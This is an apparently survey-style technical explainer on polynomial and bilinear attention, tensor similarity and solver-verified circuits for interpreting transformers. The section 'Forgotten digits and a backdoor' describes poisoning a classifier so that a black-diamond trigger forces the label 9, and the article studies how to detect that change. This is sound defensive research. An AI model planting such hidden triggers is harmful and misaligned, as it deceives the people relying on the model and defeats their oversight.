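Katharopoulos and colleagues note that reproducing the exponential exactly would take infinitely many products per token, one for each combination of query entries at every power. This is why softmax attention cannot use the reordering, and also why it can be more selective than attention with any fixed power.

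### Rotary position encoding and normalized queries

Attention scores computed from the token vectors alone do not reveal how far apart two tokens are. Many language models add this information with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Write R_m for the rotation that corresponds to m positions. The score becomes

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ R_{j−i} (W_K x_j)

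because only the difference between the two rotations remains. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0) and each position adds 30 degrees, the score is 1 at distance 0, 0.87 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 3.

The sines and cosines in R depend only on the positions, so R is a fixed matrix for any given pair of positions, and the score is still a polynomial of degree 2 in the token vectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore count bilinear attention with a causal mask and rotary encoding as a polynomial of degree 5. The reordering still works because the model can rotate each query and key by its own position before combining them. Rotary encoding complicates weight-based analysis, however, because each table now has a separate QK matrix for every distance between tokens.

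Normalizing the queries and keys, as Riggs's models do, is different because it divides by a quantity that depends on the token vectors. It discards the length of each query, so doubling x_i leaves row i of the pattern essentially unchanged. A polynomial that does not change when x_i becomes longer cannot depend on x_i. Row i does depend on x_i, so it is not a polynomial in x_i.

### Sparsemax

Sparsemax, which Somani used in place of softmax, subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

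weight_j = max(s_j − τ, 0)

with τ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 2, −1 and 2.5, τ is 1.75 and the weights are 0.25, 0 and 0.75.

As long as the same tokens have positive weights, the weights are linear in the scores. In this example, only tokens 1 and 3 are active, and their weights are

½ + (s₁ − s₃)/2 and ½ + (s₃ − s₁)/2

Multiplying these weights by the values gives a polynomial of degree 3 in the token vectors, the same degree as linear attention without a denominator. But this formula holds only while the active tokens are 1 and 3. Raising s₂ from −1 to 2 makes token 2 active, which requires a different formula.

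Sparsemax is closer to a polynomial than softmax is. Roheda and colleagues prove that a softmax layer cannot match a polynomial of degree 2 or more, even within a small region of inputs. A sparsemax head matches a cubic polynomial in each region where the set of active tokens stays the same. After running the model on a prompt, a researcher can see which tokens are active and write a formula for the head that remains exact for small changes to its inputs. With softmax, a formula that holds the attention weights fixed is generally exact only for the original inputs.

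The number of regions is the main obstacle. Any nonempty set of tokens can be the active set, so a position that sees 20 tokens has over a million possible formulas. No single table of coefficients covers them all, and multiplying out several layers would require tracking the active sets in each layer. Sparsemax also rules out the reordering, because τ depends on all the scores in a row.

An automated solver can check regions one by one, and in Somani's experiments sparsemax raised the loss of a model the size of GPT-2 Small by only about 0.06. But the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values were still hard for the solver. Somani therefore replaced the heads in some circuits with simple programs that use the tokens' identities and positions to determine where to attend. Once the program has set the attention weights for a prompt, the rest of the head is linear.

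## What polynomial attention costs in loss and ability

Riggs's January 2026 experiment appears to be the only published comparison of softmax and bilinear attention in language models of realistic size. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large web text dataset, combining bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention, and measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention slightly increased the data needed, and the fully bilinear model took about 4 percent more batches.

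The true disadvantage of bilinear attention could be larger or smaller. The second pair of query and key matrices gave the models with bilinear attention about 10 percent more parameters. If the compute per batch grows in proportion, reaching the same loss took about 14 percent more compute (1.04 × 1.10 = 1.14). For a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a softmax design that also computes two sets of scores. It did about 100 percent worse, perhaps because of poor settings or a bug, so there is no comparison at equal size. Softmax attention also ran much faster per step because it has an optimised GPU kernel. Riggs did not write one for bilinear attention and treated the steps as equally fast. The models also normalize their queries and keys, so none of the four is exactly a polynomial.

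In earlier runs with models about the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear variants did much worse. This could mean that bilinear attention improves with scale, but Riggs suspects the cause was the training code, which other people had tuned for softmax models of that size. Testing these explanations would take a wider search over settings.

Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax. A later post calls these models "conservatively 90% as efficient as a normal transformer", but reports no new experiment. Riggs thinks more efficient polynomial designs probably exist, since bilinear attention is the simplest one after squared attention.

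These findings come from a few runs, and the result was good at only one scale. No one appears to have published a scaling law for bilinear attention, which would show whether the gap grows or shrinks in larger models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used their two-layer model to study methods for comparing networks, not to compare kinds of attention.

### Selecting one token

Average loss can hide specific weaknesses. Riggs notes that bilinear attention produces denser patterns than softmax, which should make it harder to pick out one relevant token among many. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies this task in a form simple enough to solve mathematically.

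Each input is a sequence of L random vectors. The relevant token is the one with the largest component along a hidden direction, and the correct answer is that token's component along a second hidden direction. A single attention head has to learn both directions. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.

A softmax head can bring the error down to 0 at any length, by making its scores so large that the top token gets all the weight. A linear head gives each token a constant plus a multiple of its score. Its lowest error is

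1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L

where f(L) is the average value of the largest of L standard normal numbers. (This assumes that the head's score and value directions are perpendicular, which training tends to preserve.) The largest score grows slowly, from 2.5 for 100 tokens to 3.2 for 1,000, while the noise from irrelevant tokens grows with their number.

The same calculation works for bilinear attention, which can multiply two linear functions of the score to get a quadratic weight. It also shows that any head without a denominator, whatever its degree, has an error of at least (L − 1)/(2L − 1) if each token's weight depends only on that token. This is about one half for long sequences.

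| Tokens | Linear | Bilinear | Limit without a denominator | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |

The limit exists because such a head cannot compare a token's score with the others when it sets that token's weight. A score of 3 is usually the highest among 100 tokens, but sometimes another token scores 3.2, and the head then gives both a large weight. In softmax, the higher score increases the denominator, which reduces the weight of the lower-scoring token. Duranthon and colleagues also tested a normalized weight that grows more slowly than the exponential. It did better than linear attention but fell further behind softmax as sequences got longer, so the exponential matters as well as the denominator.

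Polynomial attention probably works better on language than on this task. The irrelevant scores here are random, whereas a trained model can push them towards zero and compare tokens over several layers.

Functions other than the exponential can also concentrate attention. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) analyses a case where the best token's lead over the others grows with the square root of the number of tokens, N. With linear weights, that token has a weight of about √N against a total of about N for the rest, so its share shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. Squaring the weights raises its weight to about N, which is just enough to keep its share fixed, so squaring is the borderline case. The analysis assumes that head size grows with text length, but in real models it is fixed.

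### Recall from long contexts

There is much more evidence about linear attention than about bilinear attention, because engineers want its speed on long texts. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained one softmax model and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens. Like the reordered form of bilinear attention, the linear models store earlier tokens in a running sum of fixed size. They can also erase or fade old content.

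Lindqvist and Orvieto looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text, such as an unusual surname that follows the same first name for the second time. On these tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the softmax model's. On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and 0.04. The gap was largest, at 0.52 to 0.85, when a rare token followed the same preceding token again at least 512 tokens later.

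Tokens that complete a rare pair make up only 1.7 percent of the text, so this deficit adds at most about 0.004 to the average loss. Riggs compared only average loss, so a similar weakness in bilinear attention would hardly have shown up.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested copying. With a 2,048-token passage in context, the softmax model correctly predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens in a second copy. DeltaNet, one of the linear designs, predicted 56 percent, compared with about half when it has not seen the passage before.

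Lack of memory does not explain this failure, because the same DeltaNet model copied passages of 4,096 tokens with 99.8 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on copying. However, its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. A milder intervention, applied during the last fifth of training, repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. It removed the linear models' deficit on distant rare pairs relative to the ordinary softmax model, but made them slightly worse at general language modelling.

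Bilinear attention has much more memory than these models. In single-layer tests, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a linear model can retrieve roughly one association for every 32 entries in its running sum. By their figures, one layer of their language models has about 130,000 entries, while a single bilinear head of size 128 has 2.1 million. If the same rule applies to bilinear attention, that is enough for about 65,000 associations, but no one appears to have tested this.

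Memory size seems to matter. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) compared linear and softmax attention at several text lengths. At 32 tokens, the two had equal memory and performed equally well. At 8,192 tokens, softmax had 256 times as much memory and a lower loss.

But extra memory may not be enough. Kumar, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers*, raised each score to a fixed power and divided by the sum over all tokens. In models about the size of GPT-2 Small, the loss became worse than softmax's as the training texts got longer, and the disadvantage was much larger for squared scores than for fourth powers. Adding a gate, which fades old content at a rate that depends on the current token, removed this disadvantage. Gelada and colleagues also used gates and report that, on texts of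 65,536 tokens, squared scores reach a lower loss than softmax for the same amount of compute. They measured only loss on general text, with no separate tests of recall.

*Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* shows that recall can lag far behind other abilities. One of its models has a billion parameters and combines an approximation of squared attention with softmax over a short window of recent tokens. It scored 68.7 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 67.3 percent for an ordinary softmax model. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, it scored 26 and 48 percent, while the softmax model scored 69 percent on both. The approximation gives the model far less memory than full squared or bilinear attention would, so using a polynomial probably hurts recall less than these scores suggest.

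The weakness of plain linear attention persists in larger models. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The linear attention models did about as well as softmax models on general language tests but consistently did worse at retrieval.

### Why large models keep some softmax layers

Because of this weakness, developers usually mix linear and softmax attention. According to *Delta-Matching* (2026), Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next have three linear layers for every softmax layer, and about 8 percent of the layers in Nemotron-H use softmax attention.

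In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to find out how many softmax layers a model needs when the rest use linear attention. Adding softmax layers hardly changed performance on ordinary language tasks, but it improved recall. They recommend one softmax layer for every three to six linear layers.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests a division of labour in which linear layers handle stored knowledge and very short contexts, and softmax layers recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers learn this long-range recall so much more slowly that longer training is unlikely to make up the difference. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear layers still contribute to retrieval by building the query that softmax layers use to find the right token.

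The mixture is mainly attractive for long texts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that it was slower than pure softmax attention on short inputs in tests for Mellum2, a model for code editors.

If a model used bilinear attention in three quarters of its attention layers and softmax in the rest, researchers would need to freeze attention patterns only in the softmax layers. But long-range retrieval would probably concentrate in those layers, and researchers cannot use frozen patterns to explain why a head retrieved one token instead of another.

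### Converting trained models

Researchers can also replace the softmax in an already trained model, much as Pearce and colleagues replaced the activation function in TinyLlama's MLPs. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual method, which first trains each new attention layer to imitate the softmax layer it replaces, then trains the whole model to imitate the original model's predictions.

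*Flexformer* (2026) reports that replacing softmax with fixed approximations severely damaged the performance of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters. Learned replacements that had imitated the original attention weights recovered nearly all of that performance.

Recall is again the hardest ability to preserve during conversion. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) found that performance on long-context tests rose steadily with the number of softmax layers kept, while commonsense reasoning hardly changed. Earlier claims that conversion preserves performance often relied on tests with short inputs.

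Targeted training can help models with linear attention find information in long texts. *LAWCAT* (2025) converted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 entirely to linear attention and trained it to find a passkey hidden in about 1,000 tokens of text. The converted model still performed well at 12,000 tokens, while an earlier method worked only up to about 1,000. But this test covers only the narrow skill the model was trained on.

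*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviour that a model acquired late in training, which would be another problem for safety researchers who want to study a converted model in place of the original. None of these projects aimed to produce a polynomial model, and no one appears to have converted a trained softmax model to bilinear attention.

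### Which of these designs are polynomials

Most designs known as linear attention are not polynomials in the token vectors, even ignoring normalization elsewhere in the model. The table covers only the attention step.

| Design | Polynomial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no denominator | Yes, degree 3 | Only multiplies and adds |
| RetNet | Yes, degree 3 | Old content fades at a fixed rate |
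| Bilinear attention | Yes, degree 5 | Only multiplies and adds |
| Bilinear attention in Riggs's models | No | Normalizes queries and keys |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | No | The fading rate depends on the input and stays between 0 and 1 |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | No | The strength of each update depends on the input and stays between 0 and 1 |
| Powers of scores over their sum | No | Divides by a sum that depends on the input |

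DeltaNet would be awkward even without its input-dependent factor β. Before storing a value v under a key k, it erases part of what the running sum S already holds under that key:

S_new = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

If β were constant and the keys unnormalized, the output would be a polynomial, but its degree would grow with position because each token would multiply the old sum by two more copies of a key. The degree would be 2t + 1 at token t, or 2,001 at the thousandth token, whereas bilinear attention has degree 5 at every position. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use, adds an exponential forget gate and normalizes its keys, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes.

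The gates that closed the gap for Kumar and colleagues are not polynomial either, because they pass a function of the current token through a sigmoid. A fixed decay rate for each head, as in RetNet, would keep bilinear attention polynomial, but it could not adapt to the text.

### Squared attention in *Reading Why*

A ratio can become a polynomial if its denominators are held fixed. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, use this to explain a small transformer's answers. The weight that position i gives to token j is

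|⟨q_i|k_j⟩|² / Σ_m |⟨q_i|k_m⟩|²

where ⟨q|k⟩ is the dot product of a complex-valued query and key. This resembles the Born rule, by which quantum physics turns squared amplitudes into probabilities. The model also has a version of a bilinear layer in place of each MLP, and no LayerNorm.

Tongloy and colleagues fix the denominators at their values for one input, which makes each answer's probability a polynomial of degree at most 200 in numbers representing how strongly each word is present. They can therefore divide the probability among the words with no error beyond rounding. Like other frozen models, this polynomial is exact only for that input.

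The model was trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. It reached 77.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a softmax transformer of the same size with LayerNorm. But a model that only averages word vectors, with no attention or word order, reached 77.8 percent, so these scores are weak evidence of how well each kind of attention relates words to one another.

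In an ablation, Tongloy and colleagues swapped parts of a version that uses real numbers instead of complex ones. The accuracies are averages over three runs, all without LayerNorm.

| Attention | MLP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared scores over their sum | Bilinear | 78.98% |
| Squared scores over their sum | GELU | 77.13% |
| Softmax | Bilinear | 65.65% |
| Softmax | GELU | 65.47% |

Softmax appears to reduce performance by about 13 percentage points. But Tongloy and colleagues warn that the softmax variants trained poorly without LayerNorm, at a learning rate not tuned for them, and that the result is "not a verdict on softmax attention". A plausible reason for the poor training is that softmax becomes sharper when its input vectors get longer, while the ratio of squared scores stays the same.

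The comparison between the two MLPs is more reliable, because both squared-attention models trained well. When Tongloy and colleagues deleted the word ranked most important in the explanation, the model's answer changed in 45 percent of pairs with the bilinear MLP and 27 percent with GELU. The typical sentence pair has 23 tokens, so these results don't show how well the models recall information from long texts.

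## Reading a transformer that is polynomial throughout

A transformer with bilinear MLPs, bilinear attention and no input-dependent normalization only multiplies and adds. Its weights determine every coefficient of the polynomial it computes, so researchers can analyse the whole model without storing attention patterns or normalization scales from a prompt. The closest published language model appears to be the two-layer attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which has 2.9 million parameters, no MLPs and a single division before the unembedding.

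Researchers can measure how similar two such models are, subtract one from the other, and find which internal directions affect the output most. But they can't write the polynomial out, and none of these calculations explains how the model does a task.

### More coefficients than anyone can list

Each block multiplies the degree by ten, so twelve blocks have degree 10¹². The number of coefficients grows even faster. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has up to (d + n)!/(d! n!) coefficients. A polynomial of degree 2 in two variables has up to six, for the terms x₁², x₁x₂, x₂², x₁, x₂ and the constant. The two-layer attention model has degree 25 and 256-dimensional token vectors, so each logit could have about 3.5 × 10³⁵ coefficients even for a text of one token.

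In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees. In the discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs wrote that this approach would also fail on transformers with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention, which Riggs calls tensor transformers, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

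A high degree also rules out some tools that work on a single bilinear layer. For a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2, eigenvalues give the exact largest and smallest values over all input vectors of norm 1. At degree 4, the same problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

However, the huge table of coefficients has a simple structure. It is a tensor network, a tree of small tables that are identical within each layer. Analysing the whole model therefore means working with the weight matrices without multiplying them all out.

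### Comparing two models layer by layer

Comparing two models weight by weight can be misleading, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, the hidden value from the first section, (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂), has L = (1, 2) and R = (3, −1). A second layer with L′ = 2R = (6, −2) and R′ = L/2 = (0.5, 1) computes the same polynomial, 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If D is 1 in both layers, the cosine similarity is only 0.13 for their weights but 1 for their symmetric coefficient tables.

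For deep models these tables are too large to write out, but Dooms and colleagues found a way to calculate with them one layer at a time. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this method to compare models. Suppose two bilinear layers have matrices L, R, D and L′, R′, D′. Let G be a matrix that records how similar each input of one layer is to each input of the other. Both models receive the same data, so G starts as the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

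E = (L G L′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G R′ᵀ) + (L G R′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G L′ᵀ)

G_new = ½ D E D′ᵀ

E has two terms because swapping L and R doesn't change what a layer computes. The first term matches L with L′ and R with R′, and the second matches L with R′ and R with L′. Each entry of G_new is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coefficients) of two coefficient tables, one from each model. The next layer uses G_new in place of G. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of G_new sum to the inner product of the two models' complete tables.

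For the two layers above, the four dot products are L·L′ = 2, R·R′ = 0.5, L·R′ = 2.5 and R·L′ = 20. The update gives

½(2 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 20) = 25.5

Both layers have the same table, with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2), so their inner product is 9 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 4 = 25.5. Each layer's inner product with itself is also 25.5, so their cosine similarity is 25.5/25.5 = 1. A layer that computes x₂(x₁ + x₂) has an inner product of 0.5 with the first layer and 1.5 with itself, so its similarity to the first layer is 0.5/√(25.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.08.

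Suppose that a second layer in each model squares this output. Each complete table then has 2⁴ = 16 entries, but the calculation only has to square one number, 25.5² = 650.25. At realistic sizes, the difference is much larger. Six bilinear layers with 512 dimensions have a table of about 10¹⁷⁶ entries, but if each layer has 2,048 hidden values, one update takes only about as much arithmetic as running the layer on 4,000 tokens.

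Residual connections fit the same scheme if the input includes a constant 1, because x₁ = x₁ × 1 is also a product of two entries.

### What a score of 1 guarantees

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their measure tensor similarity. For two models with coefficient tables A and B, it is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here M weights the coefficients, and the lengths ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ use the same M. The score lies between −1 and 1.

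If M averages each table over every order of its inputs, the score is 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's on all inputs. This is because each polynomial has only one possible table after the averaging, and two tables have a cosine similarity of 1 exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other.

For deep models, a similarity of 1 still proves that two models compute the same function up to scale, but models that compute the same function can also get a low score. This is because the layer-by-layer method averages over orders within each layer, since averaging over all orders at once would require writing out the full table. Suppose one model computes x₁x₂ and then squares it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Both return x₁²x₂² on every input, but their first layers have no coefficients in common, so the method gives them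 a similarity of 0. Misleadingly low scores are probably less of a problem for checkpoints from one training run than for models trained separately.

Another choice of M gives the score a meaning in terms of behaviour. It makes the inner product of two tables equal to the average inner product of the models' outputs when every input entry comes from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. For two single outputs with symmetric matrices P and Q, the average is

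2⟨P, Q⟩ + tr(P) tr(Q)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² and x₁x₂ + x₂², this gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The averages of their squares are 52 and 4, so their similarity is 2/√(52 × 4) = 0.14. In a deep model, the exact average also pairs inputs from different branches of the tree, which the layer-by-layer method does not generally reproduce.

So a score computed without data can still weight some inputs more heavily than others. For polynomials of high degree, a Gaussian average can depend mostly on inputs that almost never occur. The average of (x²⁵)², for example, comes mainly from values of x around 7 or −7, and a standard normal variable is that far from zero about once in a trillion draws.

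Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how well tensor similarity predicts behaviour on other kinds of input. They trained one-layer bilinear models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' outputs. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the right answer, so many weights had little effect on the outputs but still counted towards tensor similarity.

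This helps in finding hidden behaviour that ordinary data doesn't trigger, but it is a drawback when checking whether two models behave alike in normal use.

### Forgotten digits and a backdoor

The clearest tests of tensor similarity use image classifiers with one bilinear layer, where the researchers know what changed. In one test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s from the training data and later restored them. They compared checkpoints using only the part of the tensor that produces the score for digit 9. The checkpoints formed two groups, one trained with 9s and one without, with almost no similarity between them. Further training on unchanged data left the model in the same group.

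They also took checkpoints of another model before and after it learned to recognise 9s, and subtracted the earlier one from the later one. The result is a tensor that represents what the model learned. The first classifier became more similar to this tensor when it learned 9s, less similar when it forgot them, and more similar again when it relearned them. The two models started from different random weights, so a weight-by-weight comparison would have been much less useful.

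The second test involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added a small black diamond to 10 percent of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The trained classifier labelled 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, but its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81 percent.

They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor to measure how clearly each method detects the change. The gap in the table is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

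| What is compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if one already knows the trigger. Otherwise, tensor similarity detects the change more clearly than the other methods, and separate scores for each digit can show which answer changed.

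However, the test requires checkpoints from before the attack, so someone who receives only the finished model cannot use it. The score also does not show that the trigger is a black diamond or whether a change is harmful.

### Changes during language-model training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the same method to their two-layer language model, which they trained on the Pile. They saved 101 checkpoints and compared every pair in five ways. They report that existing methods mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions between them.

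Some evidence suggests that these periods reflect real changes. The model's predictions of common short sequences of tokens also kept changing through most of training. In a separate experiment, a one-layer model learned to add numbers modulo 113, a task for which researchers already know the algorithm that networks learn. After the model reached perfect accuracy on new examples, both the tensor and the frequencies that the algorithm uses kept changing.

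For the language model, though, no one has identified what changed at each transition. A measure that shows more periods is not necessarily more accurate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do much more to show how to detect changes than how to find the components responsible.

Riggs trained a two-layer bilinear attention model on an artificial language with known rules, then tried reading the model directly. The table from embedding to unembedding shows which words follow which. For example, "sees" follows "alice" 70 percent of the time, "helps" 20 percent and "finds" 10 percent. Four other rules involve an earlier word, such as predicting "and" after "old" when "garden" came earlier. Two appear as positive entries in the attention tables. The other two appear as negative entries, but their effects are positive because the corresponding entries in the OV matrix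 are also negative. Even in this simple case, one has to read the attention and OV tables together, because either one alone could suggest the opposite of what the model does.

### Finding the directions that matter

A similar calculation on a single model can identify which of its internal directions affect the output. Dooms and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Starting at the input, they rewrite each layer so that its outputs have perpendicular coefficient tables of length 1. They pass the leftover matrix on to the next layer, so the model's function stays the same.
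2. Starting at the output, they compute a small matrix for each layer that measures how much each direction contributes to the complete tensor.
3. They keep the directions with the largest contributions and remove the rest. A formula bounds the resulting error in the complete tensor.

Looking at each layer separately would give a different ranking. Suppose a layer outputs 10y₁ and y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are equally large, but later layers multiply the first output by 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The first output looks ten times as important as the second within the layer, but contributes only a hundredth as much in the whole model.

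The method was tested on a classifier with three bilinear layers and 256 dimensions, which recognises the same kind of digit photographs. Removing about 70 percent of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90 percent reduced it slightly. Singular value decomposition of each layer separately gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229, while the whole-model method gave values between 2 and 13, so most of the layers' apparent complexity did not affect the output.

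The first two layers were almost linear. About 90 percent of the size of their tables came from multiplying an input by the constant 1. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the eigenvectors of the last layer back to the pixels, which produced recognisable pictures of digits.

This model was easy to read partly because it made little use of its depth. Its accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a version with one bilinear layer. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret if they rely on complex interactions across layers. Computation is less of an obstacle because the time needed grows linearly with the number of layers, although it also grows with the fourth power of the width.

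### Checking circuit explanations with a solver

Somani instead starts with an explanation and tries to prove it. Somani uses the piecewise-linear models with sparsemax and LeakyReLU for this because they suit an automated solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample.

Somani's proofs concern circuits, each made of a few connections between components, with all other connections set to zero. One task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the other is to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. For each circuit, the solver checks four properties over a fixed set of inputs:

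- The circuit always gives the same answer as a short program that a person can read.
- Removing any connection changes the answer on at least one input.
- Changes to the input that should not matter do not affect the answer.
- No small change to the final residual vector affects the answer.

The last property covers infinitely many vectors, so testing examples cannot establish it. Without a final normalization, the proof is simple. Let m be the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the other one, and let u be the difference between their unembedding vectors. Changing each entry of the residual vector by at most ε reduces the lead by at most ε Σ|u_i|. The answer is therefore safe as long as

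ε < m / Σ|u_i|

For example, a lead of 0.3 and a sum of 20 give a limit of 0.015. With BandNorm, Somani's piecewise-linear normalization, the solver could not decide this property for half of the inputs in one small model. The solver did not have this problem with a version without normalization.

The solver verified all four properties for both tasks in a model with about 8,000 parameters, using 128 inputs per task. The circuits had three and six connections.

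Scaling up to a model the size of GPT-2 Small was much harder. Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model and tested them on new prompts. A quotation circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it included all 144 attention heads, so it was no longer a useful simplification.

Somani therefore replaced the attention pattern in two selected heads with a short program and further trained only the value and output matrices of those heads. The final quotation circuit goes from the embedding through the first MLP and one of these heads to the logits. Somani's verifier proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The changes to the model raised its loss on OpenWebText by about 0.036.

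The proof applies to this modified circuit and these prompts, and Somani found that the circuit fails on an input outside this set. The proof also does not show how the original model closes quotations. Before replacing the two heads, Somani disabled them, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it had another way of doing the task. Somani has not yet verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

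A wrong explanation can also look right because it agrees with the examples. In another experiment, a proposed program for tracking quotation marks matched all the data used to select it. The solver then found that the program gave the wrong answer on a short input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

A polynomial model would not necessarily make this kind of proof easier, because bilinear attention contains even more of the query-key products that are hard for Somani's solver. Tensor methods handle products well but cannot represent the thresholds in sparsemax and LeakyReLU. A solver can confirm an explanation that people understand, but so far only for small circuits and limited sets of inputs. Tensor similarity compares whole models, but reduces the comparison to a single number.

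### Exact access is not understanding

In 2026, Riggs admitted being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. Riggs was also working on a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and found them "still really hard" despite the models' mathematical advantages. Since Riggs is one of the main advocates of tensor transformers, this is significant evidence that softmax and normalization are not the only obstacles to understanding a model.

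*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers two measures for describing the remaining problem: an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the model, and its complexity, meaning how much information a person needs to follow it. A complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but far too complex. The explanation "this head copies the word that came next last time" is easy to understand but leaves out much of what a real induction head does. A good explanation has to be both faithful and simple enough to follow.

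Removing softmax and normalization makes faithfulness easier to measure but does not by itself reduce complexity. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that rewriting a model in a more compact form will often help people understand it, because the patterns a model uses often correspond to human concepts. But they warn that a shorter mathematical description can contain parts that are harder to interpret.

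Finding the shortest description of a bilinear layer is also difficult. Rewriting the layer with as few hidden values as possible means, in general, finding the rank of a third-order tensor, which is the smallest number of simple products that add up to it. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, computing this rank is NP-hard. A tensor may also have no best approximation with a chosen number of terms, although singular value decomposition gives one for any matrix.

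The polynomial 3x²y shows how this can happen. For any number n,

n(x + y/n)³ − nx³ = 3x²y + 3xy²/n + y³/n²

As n grows, the two cubes on the left approximate 3x²y more closely, but no two cubes equal it exactly. Better approximations require larger coefficients, so the two terms become huge and almost cancel. Studying either term alone would reveal little about the polynomial. Practical methods can avoid this by restricting the terms, for example by requiring perpendicular directions as Dooms and colleagues do, but a model's meaningful features may not be perpendicular.

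Exact access is most useful once someone has a candidate explanation. If the explanation is a simpler polynomial model, they can use tensor similarity to compare it with the original without choosing test inputs, which is one of the uses Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have in mind. But only a score of exactly 1 rules out any difference other than scale. If two tensors have length 1 and a similarity of 0.99, their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. A difference of that size could include a behaviour that matters on only a few inputs, such as a backdoor.
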